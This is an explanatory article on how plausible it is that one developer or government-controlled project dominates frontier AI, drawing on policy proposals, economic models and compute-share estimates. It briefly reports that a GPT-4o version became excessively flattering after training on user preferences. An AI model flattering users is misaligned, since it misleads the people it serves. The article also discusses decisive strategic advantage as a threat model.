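# Dominance of frontier AI by one company or consortium under government control: how plausible it is and what would follow

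## What dominance under government control would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write, program, do mathematics and carry out long tasks on a computer. A small number of organizations, called frontier developers, train these models. Since 2024, researchers and officials have argued over whether that number will shrink to one, a single company or consortium working closely with a state, and how this would affect safety, political power and the economy. The argument often conflates the number of developers with the degree of government control over them, though either can change without the other.

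Training a frontier model takes compute, the processing power of many thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. New York's RAISE Act, a state AI safety law that takes effect in January 2027, counts a model as a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The law separately classifies frontier developers as large if their revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Few organizations can pay for computing on this scale, and a government that wants to steer them can start by controlling their access to chips.

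Training produces a model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone can copy to have the model without repeating the training. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organization RAND that companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights without a government's help. A developer may therefore have its own reasons to want government involvement.

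The leading frontier developers in late 2026 are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. xAI and Meta also train very large models. Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Zhipu, and several release open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy and performed close to the frontier, though it traced much of their apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

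### How many developers

There may be many frontier AI developers, a few, or only one. A sole developer may be a single firm or a consortium, in which several organizations pool their frontier AI development under joint governance. A centralized project is a single project that does all frontier development in a country or an alliance, whoever owns it.

Dominance means that one developer or consortium holds capabilities that no rival can match for a long period. It depends on the size of the lead as well as the number of developers. If ten companies trained large models but one stayed years ahead of the rest, that company would be dominant. The most extreme form is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals, including states.

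Dominance also depends on whether one is looking at a single country or the whole world. If the United States and China each ran a centralized project, each country would have one developer, but the world would have two, and neither might dominate. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) therefore covers only the West, with the race against China continuing whatever the answer. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work.) Scenario writers tend to treat concentration as a separate variable. RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* sorts eight futures by how centralized AGI development becomes and by the geopolitical outcome. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, sorts five futures by concentration and by the speed of AI progress.

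### How much state control

State control needs its own scale. From light to heavy, it has roughly six steps:

1. Reporting duties. Developers must tell the state what they are building and what has gone wrong. Under the RAISE Act they have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, for example a theft of model weights that leads to someone's death.
2. Pre-release access. Officials test a model before the public gets it. A US executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary version, with up to 30 days of early access.
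3. Power over release. The government can delay, restrict or forbid a launch.
4. Directed work. Through contracts or priority orders, the state decides what a developer builds or whom it serves first. The company stays in private hands.
5. Part ownership. The state buys shares, as the US government has done with the chipmaker Intel.
6. Full ownership.

Nationalization means that a government takes ownership or full operational control of a company. Soft nationalization means that the state gains increasing control over privately owned developers through rules, contracts, access rights or minority shares, so the term can cover every step short of nationalization.

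The order of the steps is only approximate. A government that owns a tenth of a developer might have less say over a launch than one that owns nothing but can forbid it. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) lists as a policy option a "golden share", a special class of share that carries a veto over major decisions. In reply to a reader, Cheng and Katzke stressed that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* divides control in a way that is more useful for many purposes: who has custody of the model, who decides on its release, who may use it, and who has the last word in a disagreement.

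### Four cases

Four arrangements show how the two scales combine.

| Case | Number of developers | State control |
|---|---|---|
| Several regulated firms | A few | Reporting duties, up to power over release |
| Private monopoly with state contracts | One firm | Light; the state is mainly a customer |
| Government-run consortium | One consortium | Directed work, perhaps part ownership |
| Full nationalization | One, or as many as the state chooses to run | Full ownership or full operational control |

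The United States in 2026 is closest to the case of several regulated firms, and government control there can increase substantially without any firm merging or disappearing. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed successor to New York's law that would give regulators more authority to scrutinize model development, require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and possibly limit the computing resources that companies use. The Cairo Review article predicts that federal control will grow in stages, from visibility into developers' work, to conditional permission for some training runs and releases, to classified development work and government priority on computing capacity. The result would resemble the American defense industry, with private owners, security clearances and government priority in a crisis.

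China offers a stronger example of heavy control over many firms. The Cairo Review article calls this arrangement "state steering". Beijing can shape what private developers do through party channels, cybersecurity reviews, model registration, procurement and the allocation of compute, so it has less need to take them over. A takeover could also drive away the engineers and weaken the competition that made the firms useful. The House committee likewise describes open-weight releases as a deliberate Chinese strategy backed by state policy and capital, and several developers carry it out.

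A private monopoly with state contracts is the reverse case. Suppose one company pulls so far ahead that nobody can catch up, perhaps through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors, which help more in turn. Only one effective competitor remains, but the state has passed no law and bought no shares, and government departments buy the company's models as they would from any supplier. The state's control may even have weakened, because it can no longer turn to other developers, as the Pentagon could when it fell out with Anthropic in early 2026 over the company's limits on military use. This position may not last long, since the Cairo Review article argues that a state is likely to harden its stance once a private company's model becomes strategically indispensable.

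In a government-run consortium, developers pool chips, staff and research in one project, and the government sets its goals. The member companies may keep their shareholders and their other businesses. States can also be members. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sets out the pros and cons of a multinational project and comes with a draft treaty in plain English. Several companies can sell access even if there is only one developer. One design in Forethought's earlier note would limit the central project to initial training and safety testing, and require it to share models close to its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access.

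A government that takes over AI companies could merge them into the single national laboratory that people often associate with full nationalization, but it could also run them as rivals, or take one and leave the others alone. Cheng and Katzke imagine a case, set in 2035, in which the US government buys out a biotech start-up whose AI system makes bioweapons easy to design, and also bans private research into similar techniques. It is the ban that removes the competitors, since the purchase only changes the owner of one company.

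A government could also create a single dominant project without buying any companies. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. The executive branch might use it to claim so much compute for a government project that no one else could train a frontier model. Whether the law would allow this is contested, especially without support from Congress or the courts.

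Although the scales are separate, movement along one tends to affect the other. Forethought expects governments to work closely with AGI developers however many there are, and notes that they can do so through defense contracts and public-private partnerships as well as through a single project. It also argues that a government would integrate more closely with each project if there were fewer of them, because its attention is limited. Government intervention can also reduce concentration. Forethought suggests requiring the leading developer to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in training methods) used for its best model. This would be a severe intervention in a private business, intended to keep several developers competing.

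### Where the question came from

Cheng and Katzke published their analysis in August 2024, partly in answer to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had predicted that the US government would gather frontier AI into one national project. They thought this was the wrong model. They expect Washington to respond to national security worries with increasingly strong policies that make regulation and nationalization harder to tell apart, with total nationalization remaining a last resort. They present this as a prediction and do not recommend it.

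They give three reasons. First, American policymakers tend to credit private competition for the country's lead in AI and would fear losing it. Second, a takeover would meet large practical and legal obstacles. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion, the chipmaker Nvidia was worth about $3 trillion, and the big companies had integrated their AI laboratories into the rest of their business. Third, lighter measures would probably be enough. Cheng and Katzke list thirteen groups of levers, each running from mild to intrusive. For instance, oversight ranges from monitoring to permanent government liaisons inside the laboratories, and control of compute ranges from reporting to public ownership of major computing clusters.

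In two of their imagined futures, the US government tightens its control over AI companies without merging them. In one, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of top researchers with huge salaries, and the US government restricts where key staff may work and travel. In the other, set in 2029, a Chinese breakthrough in autonomous drones leads the US government to demand security clearances, seats on company boards and permits for advanced chips.

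The cost argument is strong against taking over Google or Microsoft as a whole. It is weaker against taking over only their AI laboratories, which Cheng and Katzke concede is more plausible, and weaker still for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not divisions of a larger corporation. The claim that lighter policy measures would satisfy the government in nearly all circumstances was a judgment about how officials would behave, and in 2024 there was little experience to test it against.

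Three months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made a national project the first of its 32 recommendations. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to monitor the security implications of trade with China, and all twelve members voted for the report. They asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to acquire AGI. The original Manhattan Project was the wartime American program that built the first atomic bombs. The report's definition of AGI mixes two standards. It covers systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, but adds that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a much higher standard.

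The measures the Commission proposed are milder than the government laboratory that the name "Manhattan Project" suggests. It recommended multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX" rating for items the AI industry needs, which requires suppliers to fill the rated orders before all others. This is directed work on the scale of state control. The Commission did not call for merging or buying the companies. Supporters and critics who take "Manhattan Project" to mean one state-owned project are therefore arguing about a larger project than the Commission spelled out.

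The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's more recent AI proposals are narrower. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's effort to control every layer of AI technology, from chip wafers to model weights. The recommendations that Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarizes include independent security assessments and time-limited authorization for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses. They would also require exporters of advanced AI chips to show that sales to China do not crowd out American needs.

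### Kinds of evidence

No state-controlled developer has yet dominated frontier AI, so the evidence about one is indirect. Economic theory and game theory derive what would follow from assumptions about the costs and aims of firms or states. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyzes the race to AGI as a series of games and finds that cumulative risks from misuse, misaligned AI or proliferation could create conditions for cooperation, but the size of those risks has to be estimated outside the model. Market data measure current concentration and can go out of date within months. Law sets out what a government may do, and the record of 2025 and 2026 shows what it has been willing to do, though only over a short period. Historical cases have known outcomes but involve other technologies. Statistical studies cover enough firms to separate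 a pattern from an accident, but mostly in industries unlike AI. Forecasts and polls record what people expect, while scenarios need not even do that. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents its five futures as starting points for planning, chosen for variety as well as plausibility. Policy exercises can reveal the beliefs behind a recommendation. In the exercises about the arrival of AGI that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*, participants' advice depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought the government had. Those who saw a first-mover advantage wanted a response fast enough to bypass the government's normal procedures.

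## Economic theory on whether one developer would win the market

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms could. Railways are the usual example, since a second track beside the first would cost a fortune and carry few extra passengers. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give the formal version. Let C(Q) be the cost of producing a quantity Q. Costs are "subadditive" if splitting any output between two firms costs more than leaving it with one:

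C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

AI seems to fit the definition of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more. A developer pays a large fixed cost F to train a model and a small running cost c for each answer, so Q answers cost C(Q) = F + cQ. Two firms that split the customers would each pay F, so a single firm would save one training bill. If training costs $1 billion and serving everyone costs $5 billion, one firm would spend $6 billion and two would spend $7 billion between them.

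But nearly any product with a fixed cost passes this test, including most software. Subadditivity means that one firm could supply the market at the lowest total cost, but how many firms will survive depends on how large the fixed cost F is relative to the market and how hard the firms compete.

Goldstein and Salib point out that a high fixed cost does not always create a natural monopoly. For example, once a ping-pong ball factory is at full capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next factory as cheaply as the first firm could. This point is weaker for AI, because a developer that runs out of chips can rent more and copy its model's weights onto them without a second training run.

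### The case for concentration

Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. They were writing when OpenAI's GPT-4, which had cost over $100 million to train, was well ahead of all other models. The average cost of an answer falls as a model serves more people. The same model can also do tasks as different as planning holidays and checking computer code, so a company that has paid for training can enter many industries at little extra cost. Newcomers also have to find scarce chips, buy data and lure researchers away from the leaders with higher pay. Vipra and Korinek noted that a single producer would in principle be the most efficient, because it avoids duplicate training, but would also gain substantial market power. They expected strong competition only behind the frontier, where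 chips and engineers are easier to get.

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, put more weight on user data. The first model on the market receives questions from real customers. Its developer trains on them, which improves the answers and attracts more customers, who bring more data. Narechania and Sitaraman thought this loop could make an early lead insurmountable for some models. Because of this loop and the cost of compute, they expected "only one or a few" foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many uses) in many fields. Dominance by one developer is the most concentrated outcome in that wide range.

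GPT-4's lead did not last. Fourteen months after their first paper, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 laboratories whose models had overtaken the original GPT-4 (*Concentrating Intelligence*, 2024). Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. They kept their concern about concentration but made it more conditional. Developers' spending on compute for frontier models had roughly tripled each year, which reduces the number of firms that a market of a given size can support. But the market was also growing, and they could not say whether it would grow faster than spending.

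Korinek and Vipra also warned that AI might repeat the history of digital platforms, where many companies entered and lost money for years until a shake-out left one or a few earning monopoly profits. Four forces drove that pattern: economies of scale and scope, network effects, data feedback and users' reluctance to switch. Korinek and Vipra found that economies of scale and scope were as strong in AI as in platforms. Network effects were much weaker, since one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT, and user data was not the main source of improvement.

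### The reply, and what has changed since

Goldstein and Salib answer that training costs, though large in absolute terms, are small enough relative to revenue for the market to support several firms. They compare roughly $1 billion for training GPT-5, and perhaps $5 billion for serving ChatGPT's users, with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion.

Goldstein and Salib's central argument is about fast followers, companies that match the frontier a few months late at a fraction of the price. The cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months, so a follower that waits two years pays an eighth as much. Capability also rises slowly with compute, so a company that spends a tenth as much as the leader gives up much less than nine-tenths of the performance. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which was well ahead of the original GPT-4, for a little over $5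 million. Goldstein and Salib draw a comparison with nineteenth-century railways, where the first line would have kept its monopoly only briefly if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months.

They argue that user data matters less now that developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts difficult problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to success. The scarce input is a good supply of problems and virtual environments, which engineers build. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, from the Mercatus Center, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, which is that developers can already get training data from open sources or buy it.

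Goldstein and Salib also defend a moderate amount of market power. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who won the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, showed that innovation is greatest where firms face enough competition to push them but keep enough profit to reward them. Goldstein and Salib think an industry with about four frontier firms and many quick followers may be close to that point, because the leaders earn high profits for a few months before the followers compete them away. Even if AI did become a natural monopoly, they would be inclined to do nothing at first. Utility-style regulation, where the state accepts one supplier and sets its prices and quality, would require officials to guess which line of research will succeed, which Goldstein and Salib think everybody is bad at. Their argument covers prices and innovation but not what a monopolist might do with political power, and they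 explicitly set aside the case for slowing AI down on safety grounds.

Some of the premises on both sides have since changed. No developer leads alone, as one did in 2023, and chat logs are no longer assumed to be the main source of progress. User data could matter again if models learn continually from the work they do, because the most widely used model would then gain the most experience. Prices have changed as well. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra reported that leading developers were barely covering their running costs. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that by the second half of 2026 Anthropic was earning as much as $50 million a year from a megawatt of computing capacity that typically cost $10 million to $15 million.

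The fixed cost is also now larger than the cost of the final training run. Patel estimates that leading developers have been using about half of their compute for research, a tenth for developing the model itself and the remaining 40% for serving customers. DeepSeek's $5 million figure excludes such research. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this but reply that, now the research exists, anyone can build a model at V3's level for that price. This is true and explains why last year's capabilities become cheap, but it is little help to a company that wants to produce next year's.

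Followers also need a leader's model to learn from. The House committee says Chinese developers have extracted capabilities from rivals' models. The usual way to do this is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A company that relies on distillation can get only as close to the frontier as the models the leaders have put on sale.

### How many firms the market can hold

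A simple textbook model, the Cournot model, can quantify the dispute. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the industry as a "Cournot equilibrium" in an early 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. In this model, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price settles at the level where all the output is sold.

Suppose customers spend a fixed sum S on AI each year, and N identical firms share the market. If total output is Q, the price is P = S/Q. A firm producing q earns q(S/Q − c) before fixed costs. Producing more brings in sales but pushes down the price, and the firm stops expanding when the two effects balance:

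S/Q − Sq/Q² = c

Since the firms are identical, q = Q/N, and the condition becomes P(1 − 1/N) = c. Running costs are therefore a share 1 − 1/N of revenue, and gross profit is the remaining 1/N. The industry's total gross profit is S/N, and each firm's is S/N².

A firm can stay only if this covers its yearly fixed cost F, which here means research as well as training. So firms keep entering until N reaches about √(S/F), rounded down.

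If a market is worth S = $400 billion a year and staying at the frontier costs each firm F = $25 billion a year, then √(S/F) = √16 = 4 firms survive. Each has $100 billion in revenue and spends $75 billion running its models, which leaves just enough to cover F. If F rises to $100 billion, only √4 = 2 firms survive, and the price customers pay rises from a third above the running cost to twice the running cost. A second firm would earn only S/4 after running costs, so monopoly requires F to exceed S/4, which is $100 billion a year in this market.

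The number of firms is proportional to the square root of market size divided by fixed costs, so it changes fairly slowly. Fixed costs must rise fourfold relative to the market to halve the number of firms, and if both triple every year, the number stays the same. Huge training costs alone are therefore poor evidence that a monopoly is coming. Korinek and Vipra were right to ask whether fixed costs or the market grows faster.

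Amodei expects "three, maybe four" firms, as in cloud computing. He thinks monopolies like Facebook's come from network effects, while high entry costs produce a small group of firms. A newcomer with $100 billion to invest would also need rare expertise, and its entry would reduce the profits that attracted it. In the model, three or four firms survive when the market is between 9 and 25 times the fixed cost of one developer. Amodei, who joked that his lawyers never want him to use the word "monopoly", has an obvious interest in this prediction.

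His own round figures only partly fit the model. He imagines a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half on training and half on serving customers, and takes in $150 billion. Its gross margin is two-thirds, double what the model gives for three identical firms, and it makes $50 billion after training costs. Profits that large ought to attract more competitors, unless newcomers face costs that established firms do not. He also explains how a developer can lose money while its models are profitable. In another stylized example, a model that cost $1 billion to train brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, while the company is already spending $10 billion on its successor. A firm has to pay for the next model to stay at the frontier, so comparing last year's training cost with this year's revenue makes entry look easier than it is.

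### When price competition is fierce

The result changes under Bertrand competition, in which firms set prices and sell identical products. If two firms both charge more than the running cost, either can take every customer by slightly undercutting the other, so the price falls until it only just covers running costs. Gross profit is then zero, and neither firm recovers its training costs.

A company that foresees this will not enter against an established rival, so the market ends up with one firm even if S is $400 billion and F only $1 billion. Similarly, in Goldstein and Salib's ping-pong example, two factories forced to sell at running cost would never recoup what they cost to build. This also explains why Korinek and Vipra could describe the 2024 market as fiercely competitive and still worry about monopoly. They thought its pricing was close to Bertrand competition, and firms cannot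 price that way forever.

The quantity-setting model seems closer to the industry in 2026. Amodei says developers choose how much compute to buy well before they know demand, which amounts to choosing a quantity, and demand then determines how they divide the compute between customers and research. While chips are scarce, a developer that cuts its price cannot serve all the customers it would win, so it has little reason to start a price war.

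The products also differ. Amodei says Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different kinds of coding and have different styles, and Goldstein and Salib expect some customers to keep paying for more than one. These differences weaken the case for monopoly in both economic models, since a firm with loyal customers can charge more than its running cost.

These conditions could disappear. In *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, thomaaaskirk warns that if progress slows, distillation and low switching costs could leave today's frontier developers in trouble. Models would become more alike, and customers would choose the cheapest. Even if only one frontier developer survived, it might have little monopoly power. Dylan Patel notes that anyone can rent chips, download an open-weight model such as China's Kimi and sell access at a profit. The model's developer has already paid the fixed cost and given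 the model away. The surviving frontier developer could charge high prices only for what the free models cannot do, and they would catch up on more of this while progress was slow.

A scenario from Goldstein and Salib shows why thin margins make it hard to sustain several frontier firms. By 2045, four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, but competition has cut profits to about 1% of revenue, or $100 billion each. Goldstein and Salib say prices would cover running costs and little more. If so, the companies would have to fund training from that 1%. All four could survive if staying at the frontier cost each of them less than $100 billion a year, in a world economy six times the size of today's. If training costs had grown along with the market, some would have to leave or prices would have to rise.

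### When AI speeds up its own development

Developers sell AI, but they also use it to build their next models. Korinek and Vipra call the result an "intelligence feedback loop". The laboratory with the best internal model makes the fastest progress on its successor, so its lead over rivals may keep growing. At the extreme, AI would improve itself without human help, which is known as recursive self-improvement. Korinek and Vipra think this would make a first mover's advantage grow into a large monopoly, as long as further progress does not become difficult too quickly.

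Whether the lead grows depends on whether it is measured in capability or in time. If each developer's rate of progress depends only on how good its own AI already is, a developer six months behind will reach each level of capability six months after the leader, because it gets the same boost from AI at each level. As progress accelerates, the gap in capability widens, but the lag stays at six months.

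If the follower's time lag stays fixed, faster progress widens the gap in capability. When capability multiplies by g each year and the lag is L years, the leader has g^L times the follower's capability. "Capability" here has to mean something countable, such as the amount of skilled work a developer's AI systems can do. With a six-month lag, the ratio is about 1.4 (2^0.5) if capability doubles yearly and about 2.8 (8^0.5) if it grows eightfold. In his conversation with Dylan Patel, Dwarkesh Patel speculated that the effective number of AI workers might grow a hundredfold a year under recursive self-improvement, which would make the ratio 10 for the same lag.

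In the theory of decisive strategic advantage, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's has to be high enough for the leader to overpower even states, and the leader has to use its advantage before the follower catches up. If the follower is on the same path six months behind, the leader can be a hundred times as capable only if capability grows ten-thousandfold in a year. Nobody knows what ratio would be enough against a nuclear-armed state. Six months is also a short time to turn better software into factories or weapons, though it may be ample for cyberattacks. Very fast self-improvement could therefore create a decisive advantage without lengthening the lag, but capability would have to grow far faster than it would if current trends merely accelerated.

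A longer lag between the leader and its follower would make it much easier for one developer to win the market. The lag grows if the follower progresses more slowly than the leader did at the same point. At four-fifths of the leader's speed, the follower falls another three months behind for every year of the leader's progress. At half speed, it falls another year behind. The leader could slow the follower this way by keeping its methods secret, taking compute the follower would otherwise use, or not releasing its models.

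Developers used to publish much of what they learned. According to Korinek and Vipra, competition ended the free sharing of model designs after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A follower now has to rediscover what a leader keeps secret, or hire someone who knows it. Dwarkesh Patel doubts that secrecy will hold for long. In his interview with Amodei, he argued that few technologies spread as fast as advances in AI algorithms, and that AI research depends heavily on raw intelligence, which advanced AI would make abundant.

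Dylan Patel makes the strongest economic case for centralization among these sources. He argues that whoever has the best model earns the most from each chip, so they can outbid everyone else for more chips and use them to train a still better model. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be taking half of the world's new computing capacity by the end of 2027. A rival with fewer chips runs fewer experiments, so it would progress more slowly.

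Sellers of compute can respond by raising prices, however. Patel reports that SpaceX, which built data centers before it had customers for them, was able to charge $25 million or more per megawatt. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to obtain 70% of the world's compute in 2028. Part of the leaders' advantage would then pass to the owners of chips and data centers. Patel also expects higher interest rates and political opposition to data centers to slow the build-out. His forecast has two companies at the top, and the bidding argument explains why they would pull away from everyone else but not why one would beat the other.

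A developer may also keep its best model to itself for safety, to comply with regulation or to preserve an advantage. Rivals then cannot distil it or use it in their own research. Patel points out that a six-month gap between a laboratory's internal model and the one it sells matters more as progress speeds up.

But a developer that withholds a model gets no revenue from selling it, which makes it less able to outbid others for compute. Patel thinks this constrains the leaders, who can hoard models and capture compute at the same time only if investors are patient or the models earn more when used inside the company than when sold. He believes the second condition is close to being met, and that the leading developers have already begun to move compute from customers to research.

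Self-improvement might also work against concentration. Amodei mentioned that AI models might become able to build new models themselves, and that this ability could then spread through the economy. Expertise would stop being a barrier to entry in AI, and perhaps in every other industry. He places this well after the arrival of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", by which time an early leader might have secured its position.

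### Whether a single project is inevitable

Hadshar and Davidson deny that the West is certain to end up with one AGI project. In an appendix to Forethought's note on the subject, they answer three arguments that this outcome is inevitable, based on economies of scale, decisive strategic advantage and government involvement. Some people argue that because a single project is inevitable, it would be better to start designing a good one now. Hadshar and Davidson agree that early planning would make sense if centralization were certain.

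They accept that rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but see no reason why economies of scale would leave only one. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, a second project can enter, take half of the revenue and still cover its costs. One project might be cheaper overall, but markets do not always reach the cheapest arrangement. Competition may also produce enough innovation to justify the duplicated spending, and antitrust law discourages monopoly.

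The threshold of two is too low because it assumes that the newcomer leaves prices unchanged and that running costs are negligible. In the quantity-setting model, the threshold is four. A market worth three times the fixed cost supports only one firm, since a second would earn only three-quarters of its fixed cost. If firms sell identical products and compete openly on price, a second firm could not recover its fixed cost in a market of any size. The conclusion still holds, because AGI would be worth an enormous amount, its suppliers would probably offer somewhat different products, and the theory allows revenue to exceed four times the cost of a frontier program.

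Hadshar and Davidson take the risk of a decisive strategic advantage more seriously and say they are very concerned about it. They argue that governments could prevent one. Outside overseers could watch how the leading project trains and uses its AI. The law could require the project to offer cheap access to models close to its best. Forcing it to sell weights would keep its rivals within a factor of ten in effective compute. They believe that such measures, if implemented well, could reduce the risk to very low levels.

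The rule on selling weights limits the ratio between the leader's effective compute and its followers', whereas ordinary imitation limits the leader's head start in time. Under the rule, the permitted head start therefore gets shorter as growth speeds up, which is also when each month of it becomes more valuable. Dwarkesh Patel roughly estimates that growth in compute and better algorithms together expand the effective AI workforce at the frontier about tenfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gap in effective compute equals a lead of about one year. If self-improvement raised growth to a hundredfold a year, the same gap would equal six months, and at a thousandfold, four months.

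But the rule works only if officials know about the leader's best model, even if it has never been released, and can force a sale within those few months. They may not want to force one, because selling weights to several companies gives thieves more places to steal them from, and a government that sees AI as a contest with China may prefer to have one national champion far ahead. So this part of the case shows that a decisive advantage is preventable, and therefore not inevitable, but it does not show that anyone will prevent it.

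Economics is least useful for assessing the argument from government involvement. As Hadshar and Davidson reply, a government could use contracts and partnerships with several private developers instead of a single project, but that choice is political. A government could merge developers even if the market would support ten separate ones.

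## Measurements of concentration in the AI market

The supply of AI is most concentrated in chips and data centers, and least concentrated among the firms that offer models. No developer was dominant in late 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic were growing faster than the rest of the industry. Most figures are outsiders' estimates, because developers rarely publish how many chips they use.

### Chips and data centers

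The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that in 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, and three companies had 74% of the global cloud market. Both figures are old, and the GPU share leaves out rival designs such as Google's TPUs. *Data Insights*, a series from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power equaled that of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips, more than OpenAI's whole fleet had at the end of 2025.

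The usual unit of compute is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI (2026) calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so a chip 2.3 times as fast counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. Real performance also depends on the task, so comparisons between different kinds of chip are approximate.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. It based these shares on records and estimates of who acquired chips made by five manufacturers, and it acknowledges that the data miss some owners. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the share rose from about 60% to two-thirds. The revision changed the figures by about half as much as the share rose, so the rise is more certain than either percentage.

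OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it, partly from competitors. Google, for example, supplies Anthropic with chips and also sells Gemini, which competes with Claude. Ownership is therefore a poor measure of who leads in AI, though it does show how few companies could cut off a leading developer's access to hardware.

### Which developers use the compute

At the end of 2025 OpenAI used roughly 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026). The five largest developers together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, to companies running open-weight models, and to other kinds of AI, such as systems that choose advertisements and social media posts.

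Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives an estimate for each of the five. The last column below shows each estimate divided by 16 million H100-equivalents, Epoch's reference figure for the compute in operation at the time.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
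| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The five developers' medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of an estimated total of 16 million. The total is uncertain because chips take time to install. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the 16 million figure assumes a delay of one quarter between sale and installation. If the delay was two quarters, only 12 million were running, which would raise the five developers' share to 51% and OpenAI's to almost 15%. The five developers' share was therefore probably under half, but this depends on the installation delay.

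The estimates for individual developers differ in quality. OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centers, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this capacity into a number of chips using the mix of models Nvidia was selling at the time. As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025. This gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

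The main input for Anthropic is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a motive to understate the number, and the model allows for 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Some physical evidence comes from an Amazon campus in Indiana built for Anthropic, which held about 470,000 H100-equivalents. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are weaker still, because they depend on how Google and Meta divide their chips between frontier AI, advertising and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

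Compute was fairly evenly spread among these five developers. A common measure of concentration is the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated, calculated by squaring each firm's share, adding the squares and taking the inverse. The medians in the table give 4.5. That fits the "three, maybe four" firms that Dario Amodei expects somewhat better than it fits a monopoly, although it measures only the developers' computing power and not what they achieved with it.

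### Whether two developers could absorb the rest

OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the world's operational compute at the end of 2025. Epoch offers a deliberately simple illustration of where this could lead. Suppose the two start with a joint share of 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, and after t years it is

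s(t) = 20% × (4/3)^t

This gives a share of 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five. The share doubles in ln 2 / ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years and would reach 100% after about 5.6, so the assumptions have to fail before then.

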